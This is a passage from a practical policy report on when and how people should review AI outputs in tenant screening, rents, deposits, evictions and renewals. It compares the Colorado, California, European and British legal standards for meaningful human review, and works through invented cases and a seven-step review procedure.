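Whether prior review is worth its cost depends largely on how many applicants can't pay the larger deposit. Suppose 8 percent of the larger deposits are wrong, a reviewer catches half of the errors, and each review costs $30. Suppose also that a mistaken extra deposit of $1,000 does about $100 of harm to an applicant who can pay it, through lost use of the money, and $3,000 of harm to one who can't and loses the flat. Leaving aside correct deposits that the reviewer lowers by mistake, review prevents more harm than it costs if more than about 22 percent of the applicants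 can't pay. If everyone can pay, each review prevents only $4 of harm on average.

A landlord doesn't know in advance which applicants can pay a higher deposit, so the offer should tell the applicant the standard deposit, why hers is higher, and how to say that she can't raise the money. If she says so, a person should review the deposit while the landlord holds the flat, for a day if possible. Some applicants will leave without saying so, perhaps because they assume the figure is fixed, so a landlord should also review any deposit that exceeds the standard by a set amount. Half a month's rent is a reasonable starting threshold, but a landlord whose applicants have few savings should choose a lower one.

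The reviewer should read the reason for the higher deposit before seeing the score, because displaying scores raised deposits in So's experiment. If the facts don't support the reason, the landlord should charge the standard deposit. If they do, but the applicant can't pay the full amount at once, the landlord could let her pay in instalments.

### A trigger for unusual rents

Rents for flats need much less checking, provided the data behind them is acceptable. A useful rule is to send a rent to a manager if it would change by more than 5 percent in a day, or by more than 10 percent from the last rent a person approved. For a flat at $1,850, auto-accept could set tomorrow's rent anywhere from $1,757.50 to $1,942.50. If someone swapped two digits and the software recommended $1,580, a manager would see it before a tenant signed a year's lease at that rent and the landlord lost $3,240.

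The trigger needs the second limit because small changes add up. If the rent rises by 1 percent a day for 30 days, it goes from $1,850 to about $2,494 without breaching the daily limit. With the 10 percent limit, the tenth rise would need a manager's approval. Both limits should apply equally to rises and cuts, for the same reason that one-sided guardrails were a problem at RealPage.

This kind of review takes little time. If 20 of 1,000 recommended changes a month breach a limit and a manager spends five minutes on each, the reviews take 100 minutes a month. The old rent stays in force during the check, so nobody has to wait for a flat. A landlord that reviews hundreds of changes a month probably has faulty software or limits that are too tight.

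The percentages are starting points, and a landlord should adjust them after a few months of sample audits. Many landlords can raise rents together by amounts too small to trigger review, so software may still have used competitors' confidential data to set a rent that doesn't trigger it.

The table applies the four classes to prices for new tenants. Increases for existing tenants need separate treatment, because a tenant who refuses one may have to move.

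| Price output | Class | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Rent for a flat, within the limits | Automatic action with sample audit | The software uses only the landlord's own data and public data, and treats rises and cuts alike |
| Rent for a flat, outside the limits | Prior review | The old rent applies until a manager has checked the flat's details and the data |
| Rent based on competitors' confidential data | Not used at all | Human approval doesn't change the class |
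| Standard deposit or fee that everyone pays | Automatic action with sample audit | The landlord publishes the amount and refunds errors to everyone affected |
| Personal deposit up to half a month's rent above the standard | Automatic action with review on request | The applicant knows the standard amount and the reason, and can pay |
| Larger personal deposit, or one the applicant says she can't pay | Prior review | The reviewer checks the reason and can lower the deposit |
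| Rent above the advertised figure for one applicant | Prior review | The reviewer finds a lawful reason other than her ability to pay more |

The first row is stricter than RealPage's settlement, which lets the company train its models on other owners' nonpublic data once the data is a year old. A landlord using those models may be within the terms of the settlement, but should check that they also comply with state and city law before turning on auto-accept.

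## Renewals, non-renewals and eviction referrals

Once a tenant has moved in, her landlord has better evidence about her than any screening report contains, including her payment history, repair requests and letters. A reviewer can often check an AI output against these records in a few minutes. The tenant has more at stake than an applicant, because she can lose her current home if the decision is wrong. The landlord also has more time, because the lease usually has weeks or months left when the landlord decides whether to renew it.

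A landlord's records can be wrong. A rent ledger, the record of what each tenant owes and has paid, may omit a payment that hasn't cleared or include a charge the tenant never owed. If the landlord then refers the tenant to a lawyer or filing company for eviction, the file they receive will include the wrong balance.

### Automatic notices and mass filing

*Can Eviction Tech Make a Better Landlord?* (Capps, 2020) describes software that let landlords file evictions in bulk before the current generation of AI. ClickNotices connected to a landlord's accounting software, tracked late rent and generated hundreds of late notices at once. A few more keystrokes produced the papers for a lawsuit. In Maryland, the filing company could send its own agent to rent court instead of a lawyer. A tenants' lawyer told Capps that these agents typically brought a spreadsheet of names and alleged debts and little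 else. If the tenant doesn't appear, the landlord wins by default, so a wrong balance that no one has checked can lead to an eviction order.

The company's chief executive said that court was a last resort and that automated texts and emails gave tenants more chance to settle. He has a point about simple reminders, because Maryland required no notice before an eviction filing at the time, so some tenants first learned of a problem when the sheriff posted a court notice.

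Many landlords file for eviction routinely. Baltimore has about 140,000 eviction filings a year for 125,000 rental units, but only 6,500 end in removal, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *Deterring Serial Eviction Filing* (2025). The National Low Income Housing Coalition's *Large Landlords More Likely to Engage in Serial Eviction Filing* reports that 64 percent of filings in Washington, DC, between 2014 and 2019 were part of a series against the same household. Texas Housers' *When eviction becomes business as usual* (2026) reports a share of roughly 60 to 70 percent at four properties in Bexar County, Texas. Many of these landlords were probably using the court to collect rent.

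None of these figures separates filings by software from filings by hand. Indirect evidence suggests that individual judgement reduces filing. Planetizen's *How Ownership Structure Impacts Eviction Rates* summarises a study by Henry Gomory in which large landlords filed 186 percent more often than small ones. Buildings had similar filing rates before a sale, but a building's rate quadrupled in the year a large owner bought it. Gomory attributes the gap partly to small landlords' informal decisions.

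Vendors now advertise AI for handling evictions. EvictIQ (2026) claims that its "AI-powered" platform has processed more than 10,000 evictions in Georgia with an error rate below 3 percent, but doesn't explain what counts as an error. Suppose 3 percent of filings are mistaken, and a reviewer costs $30 a case and catches half of the mistakes. Review then pays for itself if a mistaken filing does more than $2,000 of harm, ignoring correct filings that the reviewer wrongly stops. A filing can easily do that much harm, because it can stay on the tenant's record and keep her from renting another flat even if she wins the case.

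### What a ledger can get wrong

The best-documented errors come from Minnesota, in cases that don't depend on AI. *Attorney General Ellison sues landlords for defrauding State, charging tenants illegal fees* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2025) describes a complaint against Monarch, a large property manager. To receive state rent aid during the pandemic, landlords had to promise not to file for eviction within 30 days of a payment, or over rent that the aid had covered. The state alleges that Monarch and related companies took $259,000 and then filed 44 eviction actions, dozens of them over months the state had paid for. A reviewer should therefore check for subsidy and aid payments, including approved payments that haven't arrived, before anyone files.

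Even an accurate payment record can include a charge that the tenant never owed. In October 2023 the same office asked a court to stop another landlord, Investment Property Group, from evicting 21 tenants over unpaid gas charges that the office said were illegal (*Attorney General Ellison files emergency motion, lawsuit to protect tenants*, 2023). The company later agreed to pay $1.8 million in restitution, according to *Attorney General Ellison secures over $5 million in relief for Minnesota renters* (2025). A reviewer who confirmed only that the charges were unpaid would have approved all 21 evictions, so reviewers also have to check that the lease and the law allow each charge.

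Some errors call for changing the software more than adding a reviewer. International Business Times UK's *Tenant Claims Landlord's Automated System Threatens Eviction Every Month* (2026) reports an unverified Reddit post by a Kentucky tenant who says she receives a seven-day notice to vacate every month. She says this happens because rent leaves her account on the 1st but takes another 48 hours to appear in the landlord's ledger. Staff allegedly told her to ignore the notices. If the post is accurate, the landlord could solve the problem by delaying notices until payments have cleared.

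Automatic messages can also mislead a tenant who really does owe rent. In Raleigh, North Carolina, Laura Mack owed $3,934.17 when an email on 8 November 2026 seemed to accept payment on the 30th. She was locked out on the 19th. Staff told her that the complex's AI assistant had agreed to the date by mistake, according to Sukheja's *Woman evicted from North Carolina home*. The property manager neither confirmed nor denied that AI wrote the emails, according to Jennings's *Raleigh Tenant Gets An Email Saying She Has Until The 30th*. A court had already ruled for the landlord on 23 October, so the assistant didn't decide the eviction, but Mack may have lost time she needed to find another home because of the email. Once a landlord files a case, an employee should approve every message about payment dates.

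### Camera evidence in public housing

In the Washington Post investigation *Eyes on the poor*, MacMillan (2023) found public housing agencies using security cameras to enforce minor lease rules. In Steubenville, Ohio, an agency trying to evict tenants showed a judge footage of a man spitting in a hallway and a woman removing a cart from a laundry room. In New Bedford, Massachusetts, the authority suspected that Tania Acabou's former husband was living with her, which would break a limit of 21 overnight visits a year. Staff placed a digital marker beside her front door, and the software retrieved all footage of movement near it.

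Such a search can show that a man came and went, but not whether he lived there. Acabou said he lived elsewhere and helped with the children while she worked and studied, and that she gave the authority evidence of his other address. She eventually agreed to leave to avoid an eviction on her record, and moved to a smaller, more expensive flat.

A reviewer who asks the tenant can learn what a camera did not show. Melanie Otis, who has vision loss, faced eviction in Steubenville after a camera recorded her lending her key fob to an unauthorised guest. The agency let her stay after she explained that the guest was a friend bringing her groceries. It should have asked before threatening to evict her, and it may also have had to consider whether her disability entitled her to an exception. Asking the tenant can also supply context missed by software that searches tenants' messages. If a tenant's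 sister is her carer and the tenant writes that she is staying for a month, the software might flag the sister as an unauthorised occupant.

Facial recognition adds the risk of identifying the wrong person. Of 41 agencies that told the Post they had bought cameras with federal grants, 11 had systems with facial recognition. In Scott County, Virginia, the system had made one match with the agency's list of banned people, and that match was correct. A research firm that tested a camera of the same make found that about 15 percent of its matches were wrong, and up to 85 percent when people wore masks or stood at an angle. The manufacturer put its accuracy above 99 percent and said the testers hadn't used the most precise setting.

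In April 2023, HUD barred future recipients of its security grants from spending them on facial recognition, but agencies could keep the systems they had. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) concluded that camera systems play a growing role in evictions for minor infractions. MacMillan found no data on how often this happens, and the examples show more clearly that cameras contribute to evictions than that facial recognition does.

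### Predictions and repeat screening at renewal

There is little public evidence that AI outputs cause non-renewals. The clearest example, in Colorado's August draft rules, is hypothetical. The Apartment Association of Metro Denver's *A Welcomed Pause* tells landlords that Colorado's Act covers AI used in lease renewals. This shows that the industry takes the possibility seriously, but not how often AI leads to non-renewals. Where landlords can refuse renewal without giving a reason, tenants have no way to discover that a score was involved.

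Screening sitting tenants again may be rare, and landlords have little reason to do it. Suppose a tenant has paid on time for 24 months and a new screening report scores her at 440 because of an old medical debt. The score is meant to predict whether she will pay this landlord, but the landlord's own ledger is much more direct evidence. Rescreening could also create a fair housing problem if it removes many protected tenants at once. HOME Line, a Minnesota tenants' organisation, describes a class action on related grounds by tenants of Crossroads at Penn, whose owners were moving the complex upmarket. The tenants argued that the owners' practices had a disparate impact, and the case settled.

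A prediction of late payment is better used to help the tenant pay. The landlord can send her a reminder or offer instalments, and neither harms her if the prediction is wrong. If she is often late, a reviewer should find out why. A tenant whose disability benefit arrives on the 3rd may have asked to pay on the 5th, and fair housing law may require the landlord to agree.

### Where the law requires a reason

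Just-cause laws let a landlord end a tenancy only for listed reasons, such as unpaid rent, a serious lease violation or the owner's plan to move in. California, Colorado and Oregon generally apply theirs once a tenant has lived in the home for a year, with exceptions for some buildings. Federal rules require good cause in public housing, and England ended no-reason evictions of private tenants in May 2026.

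A score can't serve as the reason because it isn't something the tenant did or the owner plans to do. A landlord who claims unpaid rent has to prove which payments are missing, and a 72 percent chance that the tenant will miss one next year doesn't prove that she has missed any. If the tenant in the Colorado draft's example had lived there for a year, the state's just-cause law would probably forbid the non-renewal even if someone reviewed it carefully, because the law recognises a history of unpaid rent as a reason but not a prediction of it.

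Most states still let a private landlord decline to renew an expired lease without a reason. Texas does, but it prohibits landlords from ending a lease or raising the rent to punish a tenant who asked for repairs in the previous six months. If the tenant alleges retaliation, the landlord needs to show another reason for the decision. A software recommendation is a weak reason, especially if the software counts repair requests as a cost of keeping the tenant. A reviewer should compare the date of the recommendation with the dates of any complaints, and find out whether the complaints affected the recommendation.

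Colorado's law on automated decisions may be more lenient on software that files for eviction than on software whose predictions lead to non-renewal, even though an eviction filing is more harmful and takes the tenant straight to court. A tenant can ask for review if a prediction leads to non-renewal. But the Colorado General Assembly excluded databases, calculators and narrow data-processing tasks that neither generate an inference about a person nor materially influence the decision. A landlord could argue that this exclusion covers software that files against every tenant with an unpaid balance.

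### An 18 percent increase, day by day

In an invented example, a tenant pays $1,850 a month under a lease that ends on 30 September 2027. On 2 July, 90 days earlier, software proposes a renewal at $2,183, an increase of 18 percent. Local law requires 60 days' written notice, and the lease gives her 30 days to reply.

| Date | Days left | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 July | 90 | The software sends its proposal to a reviewer |
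| 9 July | 83 | The reviewer finishes |
| 12 July | 80 | The landlord sends the tenant the approved offer |
| 1 August | 60 | Last day for lawful notice |
| 11 August | 50 | The tenant's reply is due |
| 18 August | 43 | The landlord answers any counter-offer or request for review |
| 30 September | 0 | The old lease ends |

The reviewer finds that the landlord is advertising identical flats at $1,950. She also finds that the tenant reported a leak on 20 June, which could make a steep increase look like retaliation. She lowers the offer to $1,950, about 5 percent above the current rent.

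The tenant might well have accepted the higher figure. Staying at $2,183 would cost her an extra $3,996 over the year. Moving to one of the identical flats would cost an extra $1,200 in rent plus, say, $2,500 in moving costs, so she would save less than $300. A landlord therefore shouldn't treat a tenant's acceptance as evidence that a renewal rent was fair.

If the reviewer took until 1 August, the landlord could still give lawful notice, but the tenant's reply would be due on 31 August, leaving her only 30 days to find another home. Oregon requires 90 days' notice of a rent increase, and California requires the same for increases above 10 percent, so landlords in those states would need to start earlier. Rent caps in both states would also forbid an 18 percent increase for many older flats. The software should apply those caps before it proposes a rent.

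### Which outputs need prior review

| Output about a sitting tenant | Class | Conditions or checks |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly payment reminder | Automatic action with sample audit | Payments have had time to clear, and no court case is open |
| Formal late notice | Automatic action with review on request | Staff can withdraw it in writing, and no filing follows while the tenant disputes it |
| Eviction filing or referral | Prior review | Ledger, legality of charges, subsidies in transit, repair complaints and disability requests |
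| Renewal increase of up to 5 percent | Automatic action with review on request | It is lawful and no higher than the advertised rent for similar flats |
| Larger renewal increase | Prior review | Advertised rents, legal caps and recent complaints |
| Recommendation not to renew | Prior review | A documented reason in the landlord's own records, recent complaints and disability requests |
| Repeat screening score or predicted late payment as the only ground for non-renewal | Not used at all | None |
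| Predicted late payment used to offer instalments | Automatic action with sample audit | The tenant can decline without penalty |
| Lease-violation flag from a camera or messages | Prior review | The full footage or conversation, and the tenant's explanation |
| Facial match as the only ground for action against a tenant | Not used at all | None |

Review on request works better for small renewal increases than for refused applicants, because the landlord can finish the review before the new rent begins. If the tenant won't have an answer before her deadline to reply, the landlord should extend that deadline.

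Landlords who file in bulk will object to reviewing every case. At ten minutes each, 300 filings a month would take 50 hours. But many of those filings are repeat claims against tenants the landlord is willing to keep, and a phone call or payment plan could replace some of them. Process Street's *Tenant Eviction Workflow Software* advertises a setting that requires a manager's or lawyer's approval before a notice, filing or lockout goes ahead, though this helps only if the person approving checks the ledger first.

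## What a meaningful review consists of

Laws on automated decisions have to distinguish a person who checks an AI output from one who merely signs it. They all require the reviewer to have the power to change the decision, but they differ on what she must read, know and do. None sets out the order in which she should work, although the order probably affects how many errors she catches.

### How the legal definitions differ

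The Colorado General Assembly wrote the most detailed definition of meaningful review. The reviewer must be trained and have authority to approve, modify or override the decision. She must consider "relevant, available primary evidence" and not default to the output. She also needs enough information to understand the output's intended use and material limitations, the categories of data behind it and the principal factors that produced it.

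The European data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines explain when a person's involvement in a decision counts, and the British regulator's guidance on AI largely follows them. California's test of "human involvement" is shorter.

| Element | Colorado | California | European guidelines | British guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | To approve, modify or override | To make or change the decision | To change the decision | To go against the recommendation |
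| Evidence | Available primary evidence | The output and any other relevant information | All the relevant data | All the input data and other relevant factors |
| Competence | Training in the review | Ability to interpret and use the output | Competence to change the decision | Competence to go against the recommendation |
| Use of the output | No defaulting to it | Must analyse it | No routine application of it | Must weigh and interpret it |

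The rules differ most on what evidence the reviewer must consider. Suppose a leasing agent reads a score of 440 and the screening company's one-page summary, thinks about both, and refuses the applicant. In California this might count as human involvement, because the summary is arguably other relevant information. It would probably fail Colorado's definition, because the agent never opened the court file or the payslips, and it would probably fail in Europe too.

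Colorado's Act doesn't define "primary evidence", and landlords could dispute what counts as "available". WinnResidential hid criminal records from its own leasing staff, and a landlord that did the same could claim that the records were unavailable to the reviewer. A court would probably reject this claim, because the landlord could make the records available by changing a setting.

A Colorado reviewer has no right to see source code, model weights or other trade secrets, so she can learn that unpaid debts lowered a score, but not by how many points. Where applicable, the developer must give the landlord instructions for meaningful review. If the reviewer can't judge the score with those instructions, she should decide from the records instead.

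California's definition, unlike Colorado's, determines whether the state's rules apply. A business covered by California's rules must tell people how it would decide without the software, according to Mondaq's *California Leads The Way In Consumer-Facing AI Regulation*. If a landlord writes that description carefully, it can also serve as much of the reviewer's instructions.

Unlike the others, Britain's 2025 Act requires anyone judging whether a person's involvement was meaningful to consider how far profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour, produced the decision. This test suits tenant scores. If an agent starts from a score and adds nothing, profiling has produced the whole decision, however long she spent on the file.

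### What survived of Colorado's strict draft

In August the Colorado Department of Law proposed strict rules on who could conduct a review, whether software could help and what made a review meaningful. In October it changed the standards for reviewers, according to National Law Review's *Revised Draft Rules for the Colorado ADMT Act and Conversational AI Act* (2026). The table compares the August text with Mondaq's summary of the October draft.

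| Disputed point | August draft | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Reviewer can't be the original decision-maker or that person's subordinate, "whenever feasible" | Reviewer can be internal or external and must be free from steering and retaliation |
| AI assistance | Automated decision-making technology can't assist | It can't perform the review, but simpler tools can summarise, organise, translate or draft |
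| Changing the result | Review must be one that could change the adverse outcome | A company can argue that review is unreasonable because it could not change the outcome |

The law firms' accounts don't make clear how the adopted rules settle these points. National Law Review covers when a company can decline a review, and Barnes & Thornburg covers which outputs bring a decision under the Act, but neither describes the standards for reviewers. The October draft is the best available guide, but it isn't the final rule.

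On independence, Mondaq doesn't mention the August ban on reviewing one's own decision, so the Department may have dropped it or Mondaq may have left it out. The argument for the ban is that someone who has already refused an applicant has a reason to defend the refusal. The argument against it is partly legal, because the Act requires only that the company designate the reviewer. Crenshaw complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that several provisions of the October draft still went beyond the statute, and such a ban would be open to the same complaint.

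Independence matters less in prior review, because no person has decided anything yet. Still, the reviewer should not be the manager who chose the score threshold or a leasing agent whose commission depends on who gets the flat.

The October position on AI assistance is more practical than the August one. The August draft might have left a reviewer who can't read Spanish unsure whether she could use a tool to translate a letter from an applicant's employer in Mexico. But letting reviewers use AI summaries carries a risk. If a tool reduces a four-page court file to "eviction case, 2023" and omits that the judge dismissed the case, the reviewer will repeat the mistake. She can use a summary to find the right page, but she should read that page herself.

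At the hearing on 26 October, speakers disagreed about whether to judge if a review is meaningful by its independence and quality or by whether the reviewer ultimately changes the outcome, according to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026). Legal 500 doesn't say who took which position or mention any argument about AI assistance. It reports that consumer advocates warned against changes that would make adverse decisions harder to understand or correct. EPIC, a privacy group that testified, had joined two other organisations in urging stronger rules.

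The August draft had partly caused the confusion. It called a full reversal a sign that the review was meaningful, but it also accepted a review that confirmed a store's refusal of a credit card. Under the draft, a review therefore had to be able to change the result but did not have to change it.

It is better to judge a single review by the quality of its procedure than by whether it reverses the decision. If 92 of 100 proposed refusals are correct, a good reviewer will confirm most of them, and a landlord who judged her by reversals would push her to overturn sound decisions. Over many cases, though, good procedure isn't enough. A reviewer who follows every step but confirms 1,000 refusals, 80 of them wrong, hasn't protected any of the 80 people wrongly refused.

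### A procedure in seven steps

The procedure below would satisfy most of the definitions above. It covers the review of a tenant screening refusal before it takes effect, but the same steps apply to decisions about renewals or benefits, using different records.

| Step | What the reviewer does | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the primary evidence | Opens the application, payslips, references and court records | Judging a person by a label |
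| 2. Record a provisional judgement | Writes "accept", "refuse" or "unsure", with a reason | Reading the evidence to fit the score |
| 3. Open the output and its main factors | Compares them with her own judgement | Missing something that the software found |
| 4. Check identity and data | Compares names, birth dates and addresses, and looks up the current court record | Blaming the applicant for a stranger's record or an outdated one |
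| 5. Contact the person if a fact is in doubt | Asks for the missing fact and allows a day for the answer | Guessing at something the applicant could explain |
| 6. Decide | Confirms, changes or overturns the result | Letting the output stand because nobody chose otherwise |
| 7. Give reasons | Names the evidence that settled the case | Leaving the applicant unable to spot a remaining mistake |

Researchers haven't tested the order of the first three steps in housing, but that order also has legal value in Colorado. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) listed several kinds of evidence that a decision-maker had judged independently, starting with a judgement recorded before she had access to the output. In Mondaq's summary of the October draft, relevant evidence includes whether she independently analysed substantial primary evidence and whether internal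 documents tell staff to treat the output as authoritative. A training manual that tells agents to follow the score could therefore undo the legal benefit of a careful review.

The second step has a practical problem, because a reviewer who receives only proposed refusals knows what the software recommended before she opens the file. The landlord can reduce this problem by hiding the score and mixing in some files that the software approved. Those approvals have already taken effect, so the applicants don't have to wait, and the extra reviews can also serve as the sample audit of approvals. With one approval for every four refusals, the reviewer will still expect most files to be refusals, but she can't be sure about any particular file.

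She should still look at the output, because the software may have found a second court case that she missed, and the main factors show which records it relied on. The identity check comes after the third step so that she knows which record matters.

When the reviewer contacts the applicant, an open question works best. If she asks "Were you evicted from 14 Cedar Street?", an honest applicant and a dishonest one will both say no. If she asks for every address since 2020, an honest applicant will give a list she can check against the court file and the references.

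Sometimes the doubt remains after a day, and the reviewer needs a rule for deciding anyway. Using the earlier invented values, refusing someone over a stranger's record does $3,000 of harm, while accepting someone the landlord had good reason to refuse costs $1,500. If *q* is the probability that the record belongs to the applicant, refusing her does less expected harm only when

q × $1,500 > (1 − q) × $3,000

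This is true when *q* is above two-thirds. So a record that is as likely to belong to someone else as to the applicant is not a good enough reason to refuse her.

The reasons have to concern the individual applicant. The August draft required reasons specific to the evidence and didn't accept a recitation of the software's general logic. An applicant can't do much with "You did not meet our screening criteria," but if she is told "a court ordered your eviction from 14 Cedar Street in June 2023," she can reply that she has never lived there. In a comment to the Department, published as Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, graduate student Kerry Thornhill similarly argued that people need to be able to identify the grounds of a decision and investigate what may be wrong with them.

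### A stranger's eviction, reviewed in 25 minutes

In an invented example, Ana Maria Torres applies for a flat at $1,850 a month. The screening software finds an eviction order against an "Ana Torres", gives the applicant a score of 440, and recommends refusing her because the cut-off is 450. The case goes to a reviewer, who can't see the score or the recommendation yet.

| Minutes | What the reviewer does | What she learns |
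|---|---|---|
| 0–8 | Reads the application, payslips, landlord's reference and court record | Torres earns $6,100 a month, above the limit of $5,550. Her landlord says she has rented in Denver since January 2022. The court ordered an eviction in Pueblo, about 100 miles away, in June 2023 |
| 8–10 | Writes "accept, unless the eviction is hers" | Her view of the file without the score |
| 10–13 | Opens the output | The main factor was the Pueblo eviction |
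| 13–19 | Looks up the case on the court's website | The file has no date of birth, but the tenant signed as "Ana L. Torres" |
| 19–22 | Phones the applicant and asks for her addresses since 2020 | Torres lists Aurora and Denver, and the Denver dates match the reference |
| 22–25 | Accepts the application and writes her reasons | The middle initial, the address and the reference all point to a different person |

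The signature, the reference and the list of addresses came from different sources and agreed. No single fact settled the case, because people sometimes use a different initial and someone can rent in two cities at once.

The reviewer doesn't need to know what Torres would have scored without the eviction, because the rest of the file already supports accepting her. Asking the screening company for a new score based on the corrected data would only delay Torres's acceptance.

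Accepting Torres doesn't correct the screening company's data. The reviewer should tell her about the false match and how to dispute it, or the next landlord may receive the same record. Colorado's August draft would have made correction easier. A person's own statement that the data was wrong would have been enough if the company had obtained the data from someone else and had no documentation to support it. A landlord could reply that a court file is documentation, though a file without a date of birth is weak support for a match.

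### The same refusal, approved in 20 seconds

A second reviewer opens the same case with the recommendation already on the screen. He sees "decline" and "eviction order, June 2023", notices that the first name and surname match, and clicks "confirm". The landlord sends the refusal that afternoon and lets the flat to someone else.

Both reviewers had the same authority and training, and both could open the court file with one click. The second reviewer fails Colorado's definition because he considered no primary evidence and defaulted to the output. He also fails California's because he analysed nothing beyond the output. Staney lists the time a decision-maker had as relevant evidence under Colorado's adopted rules on influence, so a record of 20 seconds would make it hard for the landlord to claim that the reviewer judged independently.

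His review may also have left Torres worse off than no review. In one of the August draft's sample notices, a school tells a student that "a human reviewer verified the outcome". If Torres received a similar notice, she could reasonably assume that somebody had checked the eviction, and she might not contest it.

A quick review can be a good one. If the court file had given a birth date 20 years before Torres's, a reviewer could have correctly ruled out the match in 20 seconds. One decisive fact may be enough to overturn a refusal that rests on a single record. Confirming the refusal usually takes longer, because the reviewer has to establish that the record is the applicant's, is current and justifies the refusal. A landlord should worry more about quick confirmations than about quick reversals.

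### How many reviewers a landlord needs

If a landlord has 400 adverse outputs a month that need prior review, and each review takes 25 minutes, the reviews take about 167 hours. If each reviewer has 130 working hours a month after holidays, training and meetings, the landlord needs about 1.3 reviewers. Approving all 400 at 20 seconds each would take just over two hours, so landlords under pressure to cut costs will be tempted to do that.

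Using the invented values from earlier, the 400 reviews would cost the landlord $12,000 a month and produce a net benefit of about $19,400, mostly for applicants.

An average of 1.3 reviewers isn't enough, because applications don't arrive evenly. If 600 refusals need review in July, the work takes 250 hours, or 1.9 reviewers. If one person is on holiday, a single colleague can complete only 312 reviews in a month, leaving 88 of the usual 400 undone. The landlord should train leasing managers or other staff to cover these gaps. It shouldn't let refusals go out automatically when the queue gets long, because applicants would then have the least protection in the months when competition for flats is highest.

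Managers can also undermine a review without telling anyone how to decide. Suppose a reviewer has 6.2 working hours a day and her manager expects 40 completed cases. She has about nine minutes for each, so she will probably skip the court website and the phone call. The August draft said that upper management must not steer the reviewer's decisions. A quota doesn't steer any particular decision, but it encourages reviewers to accept the system's output whenever they are in doubt, because confirming is quicker than investigating.

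Improving the data is a safer way to reduce reviewers' work than making them review faster. If the landlord requires the screening company to match at least a full date of birth before reporting a record, and this removes 60 doubtful matches a month, reviewers save 25 hours. Those applicants also aren't left under suspicion while someone checks. The stricter rule would miss some genuine records because some court files lack birth dates, so before adopting it the landlord should weigh the false matches it would prevent against the genuine records it would miss.

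Training also takes time. The August draft required training in accuracy and objectivity, in the information the software uses, and in the subject itself. For tenant screening, training in the subject means learning how to read a court file, how a voucher changes the income a tenant needs, and when a disability might require an exception.

### Landlords with no one else to ask

An owner of three flats may have no employees, and so no one else to review her decisions. California's rules probably exempt her, but Colorado's Act doesn't.

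If a landlord has two vacancies a year and the software recommends refusing five applicants for each, ten reviews at 25 minutes take about four hours a year. Getting the evidence may be harder than finding the time, so the landlord should choose a screening company that supplies the underlying records.

She doesn't need a second person for prior review and can follow the same seven steps herself. It helps to ask the screening company to send the records separately from the score, or to read the records first if they arrive together.

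Review on request is more difficult, because the applicant is asking her to reconsider her own refusal. The phrase "whenever feasible" in the August draft would have given her some room to decline. She could also argue that a review isn't commercially reasonable for so small a business, but that is a poor reason to refuse one altogether. Rereading a court file takes her less than half an hour, and the applicant may have sent a document she has never seen.

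She could ask another small landlord to review her disputed refusals and do the same for him. Each would need the applicant's permission to share the file and, to meet Colorado's definition, would have to let the other overturn the refusal. Some landlords will not want a competitor choosing their tenants, and might find it easier to accept a local landlords' association or a retired housing lawyer as the reviewer.

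If she can't find anyone, she should review the case herself, reading the applicant's new evidence before her original reasons. This protects the applicant less than an independent review would, and she should say in her reply that the same person made both decisions.

She could also stop buying scores and recommendations, and Colorado's Act would then probably not apply to her. An owner who reads the court records and calls references for ten applicants a year may lose very little without a score. She would still have to treat applicants consistently.

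### Buying review from a vendor

A landlord without enough trained staff could pay another company to review its refusals. Under the October draft, as Mondaq describes it, an external reviewer could qualify if the landlord remained accountable, the contract protected individual decisions from the landlord's influence, and the landlord supervised only the vendor's administration and performance, not particular outcomes.

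These conditions address pressure from the landlord, but Mondaq mentions none that address pressure from the screening company, which could sell the score and the review together. Its reviewers would then be looking for their own employer's mistakes, and every false match they reported would be evidence that its main product was faulty. A landlord should buy the review from a company that has no stake in the score. If the screening company is the only practical option, the landlord should check some of the confirmed refusals itself.

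The price per case can indicate how much review time the landlord is buying. Suppose a vendor charges $8 a case and pays its reviewers $30 an hour. The fee covers at most 16 minutes of a reviewer's wages, and less after overheads and profit. A 25-minute review would cost the vendor $12.50 in wages alone. The vendor may have efficient staff, but its reviewers may also be spending only 20 seconds confirming each decision.

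The vendor's reviewers also need access to the evidence. Legal 500 reports that speakers at Colorado's hearing raised the general problem that one company may hold information another needs to meet its obligations. In tenant screening, the screening company has the matching data, the landlord has the references, and the applicant knows where she has lived. The contract should let reviewers obtain records from both companies and phone the applicant.

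Many landlords will resist giving an outside company the final say over who moves in. They could have the vendor only check facts, such as whether the eviction in Pueblo belongs to Torres, and make the decision themselves. This is a sensible way to catch false matches, but it probably doesn't meet Colorado's definition on its own, because the vendor's reviewer couldn't override the refusal. Someone at the landlord's office who can override it would still have to read the findings and the evidence, which takes more than 20 seconds but less time than reviewing the application from scratch.

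## Records that show a review took place and whether it works

A good review record lets someone else tell, a year later, whether a reviewer studied the file for 25 minutes or clicked "confirm" after 20 seconds. The applicant can receive the same refusal in both cases. The record can't show that the decision was right, so a housing provider also has to recheck a sample of decisions.

### What a review record contains

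In a hypothetical example, Daniel Price applies for a flat renting for $1,850 a month, and the screening software recommends refusing him. The reviewer agrees and leaves this record.

| Field | Entry | What it helps to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Output and software version | Score 430, "decline", version 6.2, 14 January 2027, 09:02 | Which software produced the recommendation |
| Data used | Credit file of 12 January; eviction record from the county court, bought through a data broker | What the score was based on, and where an error could have come from |
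| Evidence consulted | Court file opened 10:05, payslips 10:09, landlord's reference 10:12 | That the reviewer looked beyond the label |
| Provisional judgement | "Refuse: recent eviction for unpaid rent", saved 10:16; output opened 10:17 | That she formed a view before seeing the score |
| Final decision | Refusal confirmed, 10:31 | That a person made a choice |
| Reasons | "Court ordered eviction in March 2026 over $4,200 in rent. Birth date matches. Applicant said by phone that he still owes it." | That the decision rests on facts about this applicant |
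| Reviewer | M. Osei, can override, trained November 2026 | That she had the authority and training |
| Time spent | 26 minutes | That she had time to do the work |
| Time the decision took effect | Refusal sent 11:15 | That the review came first |

The last field is easy to leave out, but it shows whether the review came before the refusal was sent. If the software had sent the refusal at 09:03, the review would not have come first, even if every other entry were the same.

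The system should automatically log the times and the files opened, because entries that a reviewer types in afterwards are weak evidence. It should add corrections as new entries and keep the old ones. Even then, the log shows only that Osei opened the court file, not that she read it carefully.

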